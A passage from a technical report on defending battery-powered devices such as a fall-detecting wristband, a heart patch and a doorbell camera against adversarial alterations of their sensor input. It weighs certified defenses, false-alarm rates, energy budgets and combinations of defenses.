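| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

Certified accuracy is misleading without the last column. With τ set to 1, HiCert certifies every photo only because it raises an alarm on every one. Even the simplest check would cause thousands of false alarms a day at the wristband's rate. That many might be acceptable at a checkpoint where a guard reviews doubtful photos, but probably not for a doorbell camera.

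HiCert used 36 masks, so it needed 37 passes per photo and took 155 ms on a graphics processor, compared with 4 ms for one pass. On the wristband, 37 passes would use 19% of the battery a day. With four larger masks, HiCert took 20 ms and certified almost as many photos, but false alarms rose modestly. Its five passes would use 2.6% of the wristband's battery a day, within the 5% allowance.

The same proof would work for motion data if the attacker could disturb only one short stretch of a window, for example with a brief burst of sound. For a window of 125 readings and a burst of up to 10 readings (0.2 seconds), four masks of 38 readings each are enough to cover every possible position of the burst. But each mask hides 0.76 seconds, which could include the whole impact of a fall, so genuine falls would often set off the tampering alarm. Zhou and colleagues tested only photos, so the false-alarm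 rate on motion data is unknown.

### How many false alarms are too many?

The number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of clean windows. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often attacks happen:

share of real alarms = detected attacks / (detected attacks + false alarms).

The table applies this to the wristband's 34,560 windows a day and assumes that the detector catches every attack.

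| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms, one attacked window a day | Real alarms, one attacked window a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,728 | 0.06% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 2.8% | 0.008% |
| 0.01% | 3.5 | 22% | 0.08% |
| 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵ | 0.35 | 74% | 0.8% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 97% of the alarms would be false even for someone attacked every day. At 0.001%, the device would raise a false alarm about every three days. Most wearers will never be attacked, so every alarm they see will be false.

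Adversarial training can cause more errors than an attack detector causes false alarms. If it lowered clean accuracy by one point, the wristband would misclassify about 346 more windows a day, ten times as many as a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag. For a step counter, the attack detector would do less damage. For a fall detector, the comparison depends on which windows the model gets wrong, since confusing walking with climbing stairs does no harm.

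A device can reduce false alarms by checking fewer windows of sensor data. A model that identifies the wearer by pulse might run ten times a day, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every 100 days. A fall detector could check only windows with a large spike in acceleration, because an attacker limited to small alterations can't hide the spike. If 100 windows a day contained such a spike, the same rate would mean one false alarm every ten days.

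Waiting for two alarms in a row is less reliable. If false alarms were independent, a 0.1% rate would produce two in a row about once a month, but a loose strap or a new kind of exercise could set off many, one after another. The device would also miss an attack that needed to alter only one window.

### What should the device do after an alarm?

In the two arrangements Paul and Zuzak describe, the device either holds back each answer until the check is complete, or releases it immediately and sends an alert if the check fails. Holding back an answer for 1.64 ms makes no practical difference on a wristband. Releasing it first makes sense only when the check is slow and the device can undo whatever it did in the meantime, as a step counter can by subtracting a few steps. An insulin pump has to wait for the check because it can't take back a dose.

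A step counter can discard the flagged window. At 35 false alarms a day, it would lose about 86 seconds of data. A phone that unlocks by pulse can respond to a flag by asking for a PIN, which is safe and only slightly annoying.

As with abstentions in randomized smoothing, a fall detector can't discard flagged windows, because an attacker could use them to hide a fall. Calling a caregiver 35 times a day isn't practical either. A better first step is to check the next few windows, much as Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several photos before making a decision. If the wearer is walking normally 10 seconds later, the device can ignore the flag. If the wearer is lying still, it can vibrate and ask for a response, then call for help if none comes. An attacker who can alter every later window could still make the wearer appear to be walking, so the device should confirm the walking with a simple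 measure of movement that doesn't depend on the model.

When a detector flags part of a heart trace as a possible attack, a medical patch should normally keep recording and mark that part for a clinician. Discarding it could remove the only evidence of an arrhythmia, because an unusual heartbeat is the kind of clean input that a detector might mistake for an attack.

Any of these devices can also store the raw readings from flagged windows. Thirty-five windows a day, each with 150 one-byte values, take up about 5 KB. If the wearer agrees to share the readings, the developer can use them to find out what causes false alarms and set a better threshold.

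## How should the defenses be chosen and combined for a given device?

For a battery-powered wearable, the best starting point is usually an adversarially trained 8-bit model, with slow checks run only on the few windows of input where a wrong answer would do serious harm. The rule that selects those windows must still work when an attacker slightly alters the input. Many plausible combinations fail this requirement because the second stage never runs if an attacker fools the first.

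### What each defense needs and how it fails

The table compares the defenses, with passes counted for the imaginary wristband. Every defense except the filter, the power-trace detector and the masked copies also requires a developer who can train the model.

| Defense | When the work happens | Passes per window | Extra memory | Assurance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training | 1, perhaps of a larger network | None for the same network | Accuracy under the attacks tried | A stronger attack, or a network too small to learn |
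| Simple filter | Every window | Just over 1 | Almost none | Accuracy under the attacks tried | An alteration shaped to pass through the filter |
| Cleaning autoencoder | Training and every window | About 1.5 to 2 | A second network | Accuracy under the attacks tried | An attack that includes the autoencoder |
| Average of six networks | Training and every window | 6 | Five more networks | Accuracy under the attacks tried | An attack on all six at once |
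| Power-trace detector (AdvScan) | Preparation on the chip and every window | About 1.2 | 10 KB per activity | An alarm without proof | An attack that imitates normal activations |
| Masked copies (HiCert) | Every window | 5 to 37 | Almost none | Proof that a successful patch sets off an alarm | Frequent false alarms |
| Randomized smoothing | Training and every window | 100 to 1,000 or more | Almost none | ℓ2 proof with a small failure probability | Battery drain, abstentions, noise that hides the signal |
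| Interval bounds | Training and every window | 2 to 3 | Twice the working memory | ℓ∞ proof | Low clean accuracy |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Mostly training | 1 | One constant | ℓ2 proof | Low clean accuracy, or rounding errors |
| Smoothed decision stumps | Every window | About 45 ms of arithmetic | 40 KB | Exact ℓ2 proof for computed features | An attacker who alters readings, not features |

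### How far do published comparisons help?

The survey *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* compares defenses under standard attacks and under attacks adapted to each defense. Accuracy was 6 to 23 points lower under the adapted attacks, and the certified method had the smallest drop. The survey also reports a clean-accuracy loss of 15–30% for certified methods and 5–15% for implicit ones. Four of its seven comparisons are relevant to wearables.

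| Defense | Clean | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, activity recognition | 87% | 65% | 42% | Larger budget, or transfer from another model |
| Data augmentation, time series | 92% | 58% | 35% | Attacks unlike the augmentations |
| Sensor consistency check | 93% | 82% | 64% | Coordinated changes to several sensors |
| Smoothing with self-ensemble, time series | 78% | 68% | 62% | Alterations beyond the certified radius |

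These rows can't be used to rank the defenses because they come from different datasets with different budgets, and the survey says the experiments differ too much for a formal meta-analysis. Part of the 23-point drop for adversarial training probably comes from a larger budget rather than a better search. The sensor row seems to give detection accuracy, not classification accuracy. The 92% for data augmentation is well above the 83.9% that Han measured for the augmentation ensemble with InceptionTime.

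The advantage of certified methods doesn't depend on those numbers, since no attack within the proven radius can lower certified accuracy. They lose more clean accuracy on some signals than on others, and the smoothing results on motion data were much better than the survey's range suggests.

The survey recommends augmentation-based defenses for wearables because it rates their overhead as low, but that rating is based on training time. At inference, Han's ensemble needs six passes per window, whereas an adversarially trained network needs one.

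In their review of on-device inference, Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn more generally that advanced protections such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, may be impractical on constrained devices. They also warn that one solution can't suit devices as different as a laptop and an RFID tag. The review has no running times for the defenses in the table above, because none of the 44 defense papers it covers deals with adversarial examples.

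About two thirds of those papers describe ways to stop people from copying the model, often by running part of it in a protected area of the processor. This can indirectly help against attacks, which work less well without the exact model. But researchers have repeatedly bypassed protected areas, so the model should be robust even if it is hidden.

### An order for the decision

The questions below go from those that a designer can answer in a day to those that need weeks of training or recording.

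1. Who is the attacker, and which mistake does harm? An attacker who can replace the whole signal calls for a secure link or a tamper-resistant case. If the worst mistake is a wrong step count, the designer can stop after testing for tilted straps and noisy sensors.
2. How many passes fit? The designer times the 8-bit model on the target chip and applies the cost formula. Burzer and colleagues use windows that overlap by half, a common choice that doubles the number of windows. With such windows, the wristband's allowance of nine passes would drop to four.
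3. Can the developer retrain the model? If so, adversarial training is the default. If the model is a sealed program, the remaining options are filters, masked copies and detectors that read only inputs, outputs or power use. Smoothing also runs on a sealed model, but a model that has never seen noisy data usually does badly.
4. Which windows need a proof, and against which alterations? A proof for every window rules out ordinary smoothing on a wristband. A proof for fifty windows a day doesn't.
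5. How many false alarms can the wearer tolerate, and what will the device do after one? If it has no safe response, a detector can only log data for the developer.

The survey instead starts from the need for a proof, and recommends provable methods for safety-critical medical devices despite their accuracy losses. It names self-ensemble smoothing as the best of these methods for time series. On the wristband, that method would need the energy of 26 batteries a day. Safety is a good reason to want a proof, but a designer who checks energy use as the second step will rule this method out before spending weeks on training.

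The survey also advises against transformers for wearables, citing a study that found them less robust than convolutional and recurrent networks. Convolutional networks are more practical than recurrent ones on a microcontroller. Guan-LSTM, a recurrent network in the benchmark by Burzer and colleagues, didn't fit in flash memory for any of the 29 datasets, because the software writes out the network's loop once for every time step.

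### What to measure on the finished device

Results for the float model on a workstation can't settle the choice. The following measurements should use the 8-bit model with every filter, detector and fallback in place:

- Time and energy, both for an average day and for the slowest window. Burzer and colleagues measured current 100,000 times a second during inference. One timed run per input shape was enough, because a microcontroller without an operating system takes the same time on each run.
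- Flash and peak working memory. LITEWAY-Light has slightly fewer parameters than its sibling LITEWAY but used 78 KB of working memory on average, compared with 53 KB, because the conversion tool left some values in floating point.
- Clean accuracy on people absent from training, with missed falls counted separately.
- Robust accuracy under direct attacks, attacks made on the float model, and attacks that use only the final label. The survey suggests weighting mistakes by severity, so that "fall" read as "sitting" counts for more than "walking" read as "running".
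- Accuracy on tilted, delayed and noisy windows.
- False alarms per day over many days of ordinary wear.
- Certified accuracy, if the device relies on a proof, with a certificate that accounts for integer rounding.

Fall recordings are scarce, so even a perfect test result leaves the miss rate uncertain. If the model catches all of 200 attacked falls, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Adding participants may not make the results carry over to new users. Across the benchmark's datasets, the drop in accuracy on new people was almost unrelated to the number of participants. Burzer and colleagues think that varied recording conditions matter more, so a test should include different straps, wrists and rooms.

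### Combinations that lose the guarantee

Suppose a detector checks every window and sends the suspicious 1% to smoothing with 100 passes. Each window then needs an average of 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 passes plus the detector, or about 1% of the wristband's battery a day. This appears to provide a certified defense with an average of one extra pass per window.

The proof covers only the windows that the detector flags. If an attack gets past the detector, the device uses the ordinary model's answer, which has no certificate. The certified accuracy of the whole system is therefore zero unless the detector has its own proof, however good the smoothing stage is. An attacker who wants to drain the battery can instead trigger the detector on every window, which would raise daily use to 52% of the battery. A daily limit on extra passes prevents that, but the designer then has to decide how to handle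 flagged windows once the limit is reached.

Certifying only the fall alarms leaves a similar gap. The certificate can show that an attacker didn't make sitting look like a fall by slightly altering the input, which protects caregivers from some fake alarms. But a fall that an attacker hides raises no alarm, so the device never checks it.

Chaining certified models can also leave the combined system without a valid guarantee. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades, which try several certified models in order and return the first certified answer. A wristband designer might run the fast Lipschitz-bounded network first and use smoothing only when that network can't certify its answer. Suppose this happens on a real fall, and the smoothed model certifies "fall". A small change to the window could then make the first network certify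 "sitting", changing the system's answer even though each model's certificate is valid.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this weakness and tested it on published cascades for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos. In the worst case, it found adversarial examples for 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% had 11% accuracy under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single member.

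Majority voting avoids the problem, but the device has to run all the models. If two of three models are certified to predict "fall" under any alteration within the same budget, no such alteration can change the majority vote. A designer can also compute two kinds of certificate for the same network, such as one from interval bounds and one from a Lipschitz constant. The prediction is certified if either certificate holds, because both describe the same function.

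### A trigger that small alterations can't switch off

A fall usually produces a spike in acceleration, and a simple threshold can find it without a neural network. Let x be the original window, δ the attacker's alteration with an ℓ2 size of at most R, and peak(x) the largest acceleration in the window, taken over all three axes together. At the moment of the original peak, the alteration can shorten the acceleration vector by no more than its own size at that moment, which is at most R. So

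peak(x + δ) ≥ peak(x) − R.

A device that normally examines windows with a peak above 2.5 g can lower the threshold to 2.29 g if the attacker's budget is 0.21 g. Every window that would trigger the check without an attack then still triggers it under attack. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the threshold has to drop by √3 × ε, because the attacker can change all three axes by ε at once.

The device uses smoothing to classify each window that triggers the check. If 50 windows a day trigger it and each gets 1,000 passes, this takes 50 × 1,000 × 0.2 mJ = 10 joules a day, or 0.75% of the battery. Each check takes 10 seconds, which is acceptable before a call for help. The processor has to pause the check briefly to run the ordinary pass on each new window.

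A fall is protected if its original peak is above 2.5 g and the smoothed model certifies "fall" around the original window with a radius of at least 0.21 g. On a workstation, the developer can count how many recorded falls meet both conditions. An attack may bring the votes on a fall close to a tie, so the device has to treat an abstention as a possible fall. The ordinary model may add alarms but must never cancel one. Apart from the small chance of an unlucky vote, these rules extend the proof from the smoothed model's prediction to the alarm.

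The guarantee works in only one direction, so it doesn't stop an attacker from pushing a near-fall over the threshold to cause a false alarm. It also doesn't cover someone who slides slowly off a chair. If training divides each channel by its standard deviation, the certified radius in the rescaled units must be at least R divided by the smallest standard deviation.

Unlike a learned detector, this trigger also limits attacks that drain the battery. An alteration of size R can't raise the peak by more than R, so an attacker can trigger the check only on windows whose original peak is above 2.08 g. The developer can count those windows in ordinary recordings and plan battery capacity for the extra checks.

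Based on the earlier timings for smartwatch data, 1,000 passes of LITEWAY-Light would take 33 seconds on a real band. Fifty such checks a day would use 3.2% of the battery, on top of 2.2% for ordinary classification. Cutting each check to 500 passes would lower the total to 3.8%, but more votes would end in abstention.

### Layers without a proof

Adversarial training and detection can reinforce each other, because a robust model forces the attacker to make larger alterations, which are usually easier to detect. The survey recommends this pairing for high-security uses. For wearables, it favors checking one sensor against another. For example, when a wrist turns, the gyroscope measures rotation while gravity shifts between the accelerometer's axes, and an attack that alters only the accelerometer breaks that relationship. Such attacks matter because, according to the survey, altering a single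 sensor defeated models that combine several sensors 50–100% of the time.

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers makes them look safer than they are. Suppose the best attack on the robust model succeeds 40% of the time and the detector misses 20% of those attacks. Multiplying gives a combined rate of 8%, but an attacker who knows about both layers will look for alterations that fool both, so the only safe figure is 40% until someone tests that kind of attack. The survey describes a test in which the attack maximizes the model's error minus a penalty for triggering the detector.

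Some defenses also interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) predicts these conflicts partly from whether two defenses act at the same stage and whether one relies on a weakness in the model. Its predictions were more accurate than a naive rule's on 30 combinations tested with two image datasets. For the defenses covered here, the conflicts are fairly easy to foresee. Adversarial training changes the activations, so the developer has to record AdvScan's power templates afterward. An adversarially trained network also can't serve as the base for smoothing unless its training included the right noise.

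### Moving the work to a phone or server

For smoothing, a phone can run 1,000 passes of LITEWAY-Light in about 2 seconds, while the microcontroller would need more than 6 minutes.

Whether this saves energy on the wristband depends on how many passes it replaces. The Wi-Fi figure from Moitra and colleagues is equivalent to about 2.2 microjoules per byte. At that rate, sending a window of 150 one-byte readings takes 0.33 mJ, compared with 0.2 mJ for a local pass. Sending a window to avoid one pass would use more energy than it saves, but sending one to avoid 1,000 passes would save nearly all the energy those passes use. The real saving would be smaller, because waking the radio and keeping a connection open also use energy.

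A phone protects privacy better than a server because the raw readings stay with the wearer. Sending only the 50 triggered windows also exposes far less data than sending a continuous stream.

A lost connection is the harder problem, because an attacker near enough to disturb a sensor by radio may also be able to jam Bluetooth. If the wristband then falls back on its ordinary model, the attacker can bypass the defense by jamming the link. The wristband should instead run the slower check itself or ask the wearer to respond. The link also needs authentication.

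An older proposal moved the choice of model off the device. In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a large image network and distilled it into six small ones. A penalty during training made the six networks' gradients point in different directions, so that an attack on one would transfer less well to the others. For each image, a scheduler on a nearby PC picked one of six Raspberry Pis at random, with probabilities chosen to do best against an attacker who knows those probabilities.

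The attackers in the tests had only substitute models. Qian and colleagues report that random selection had accuracy about 15% higher than any single model. Under the strongest attack, 58.91% of adversarial examples worked against random selection, compared with 71.26% against one fixed network. Applying the published probabilities to the PGD results gives random selection about 41% accuracy against the attacker's best choice of substitute, compared with 31% for the best fixed model.

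The gain comes from the attacker not knowing which model the device will use. An attack designed to fool all six models at once would reduce that gain, but the tests didn't include one. A visitor can also show a camera the same picture repeatedly until the device picks a vulnerable model, though someone trying to hide a fall gets only one chance.

Sending every image to a scheduler gives up much of the privacy that local inference offers. A wristband could instead store six small networks and pick one itself, which uses flash memory but still needs only one inference pass. This is a reasonable addition if the device has spare storage, but the developer would have to test it against the combined attack.

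### Three devices

For the wristband, the harmful mistake is a missed fall, and the plausible attacker is someone nearby with a loudspeaker or transmitter. The developer trains the model and can run up to nine passes per window. A good design runs a network on every window that has been adversarially trained against tilts and delays as well as small alterations. A second network, trained on noisy data, handles the triggered windows by smoothing. Together they use about 17 joules a day, or 1.3% of the battery. The wristband can also compare the accelerometer with the gyroscope and log suspicious windows without alerting anyone. If the wristband only counts steps, it needs at most the first network.

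A heart-monitoring patch paired with a phone first needs an authenticated, encrypted link. After that, the energy for sending data may be the main limit. Sending the raw trace, at 250 two-byte readings a second and the Wi-Fi rate above, would use about 95 joules a day, or 7% of a battery the size of the wristband's. Bluetooth would probably use less.

The phone is fast enough for smoothing, but running it all day would waste battery power. If the processor draws 2 watts, 100 passes of a network as small as LITEWAY-Light on each 2.5-second stretch would use roughly a fifth of a 5,000 mAh phone battery a day. A Lipschitz-bounded network can certify each stretch in one pass, and the phone's floating-point arithmetic makes the correction for rounding errors practical. The survey recommends Lipschitz constraints for medical signals and cites a heart-trace classifier that used them to cut attack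 success by 30–50%. That classifier had no certificates, so the developer would have to add them and check how many real arrhythmias the constrained network misses.

If sending the whole trace takes too much energy, the patch has to select which parts to send, and relying on its own classifier for this would let an attacker hide an arrhythmia. It can instead use a threshold again, this time to find heartbeats. If every detected beat rises above the threshold by more than R, and the trace between beats stays more than R below it, then no alteration of size R can have added or hidden a beat. The patch can safely leave out stretches with regular beats and clear margins and send the rest. This protects detection of irregular rhythms, but not diagnoses that depend on the shape of each beat, and body movement will often make the margins too small.

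A doorbell camera with an 8-bit accelerator is more likely to be attacked with a printed patch than with a faint alteration to the image, and the harmful mistake is missing a person. If one pass through the model takes 5 ms and the camera checks two photos a second, it has time for 100 passes per photo. The version of HiCert with four large masks would use five of them, or 25 ms. HiCert needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even if the manufacturer licensed the person detector as a program it can't inspect or modify.

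The false-alarm rate would be too high if each alarm sent a message to the owner, but the camera can record a short clip instead, so a false alarm wastes only a little storage. The camera can also run the check only when a separate infrared motion sensor responds, since a printed patch can't change that sensor's reading. The developer still has to confirm that the accelerator supports every operation in the model. Layers that fall back to the ordinary processor can cancel the speed advantage, as happened with the 8-bit brain-signal network on the Jetson.
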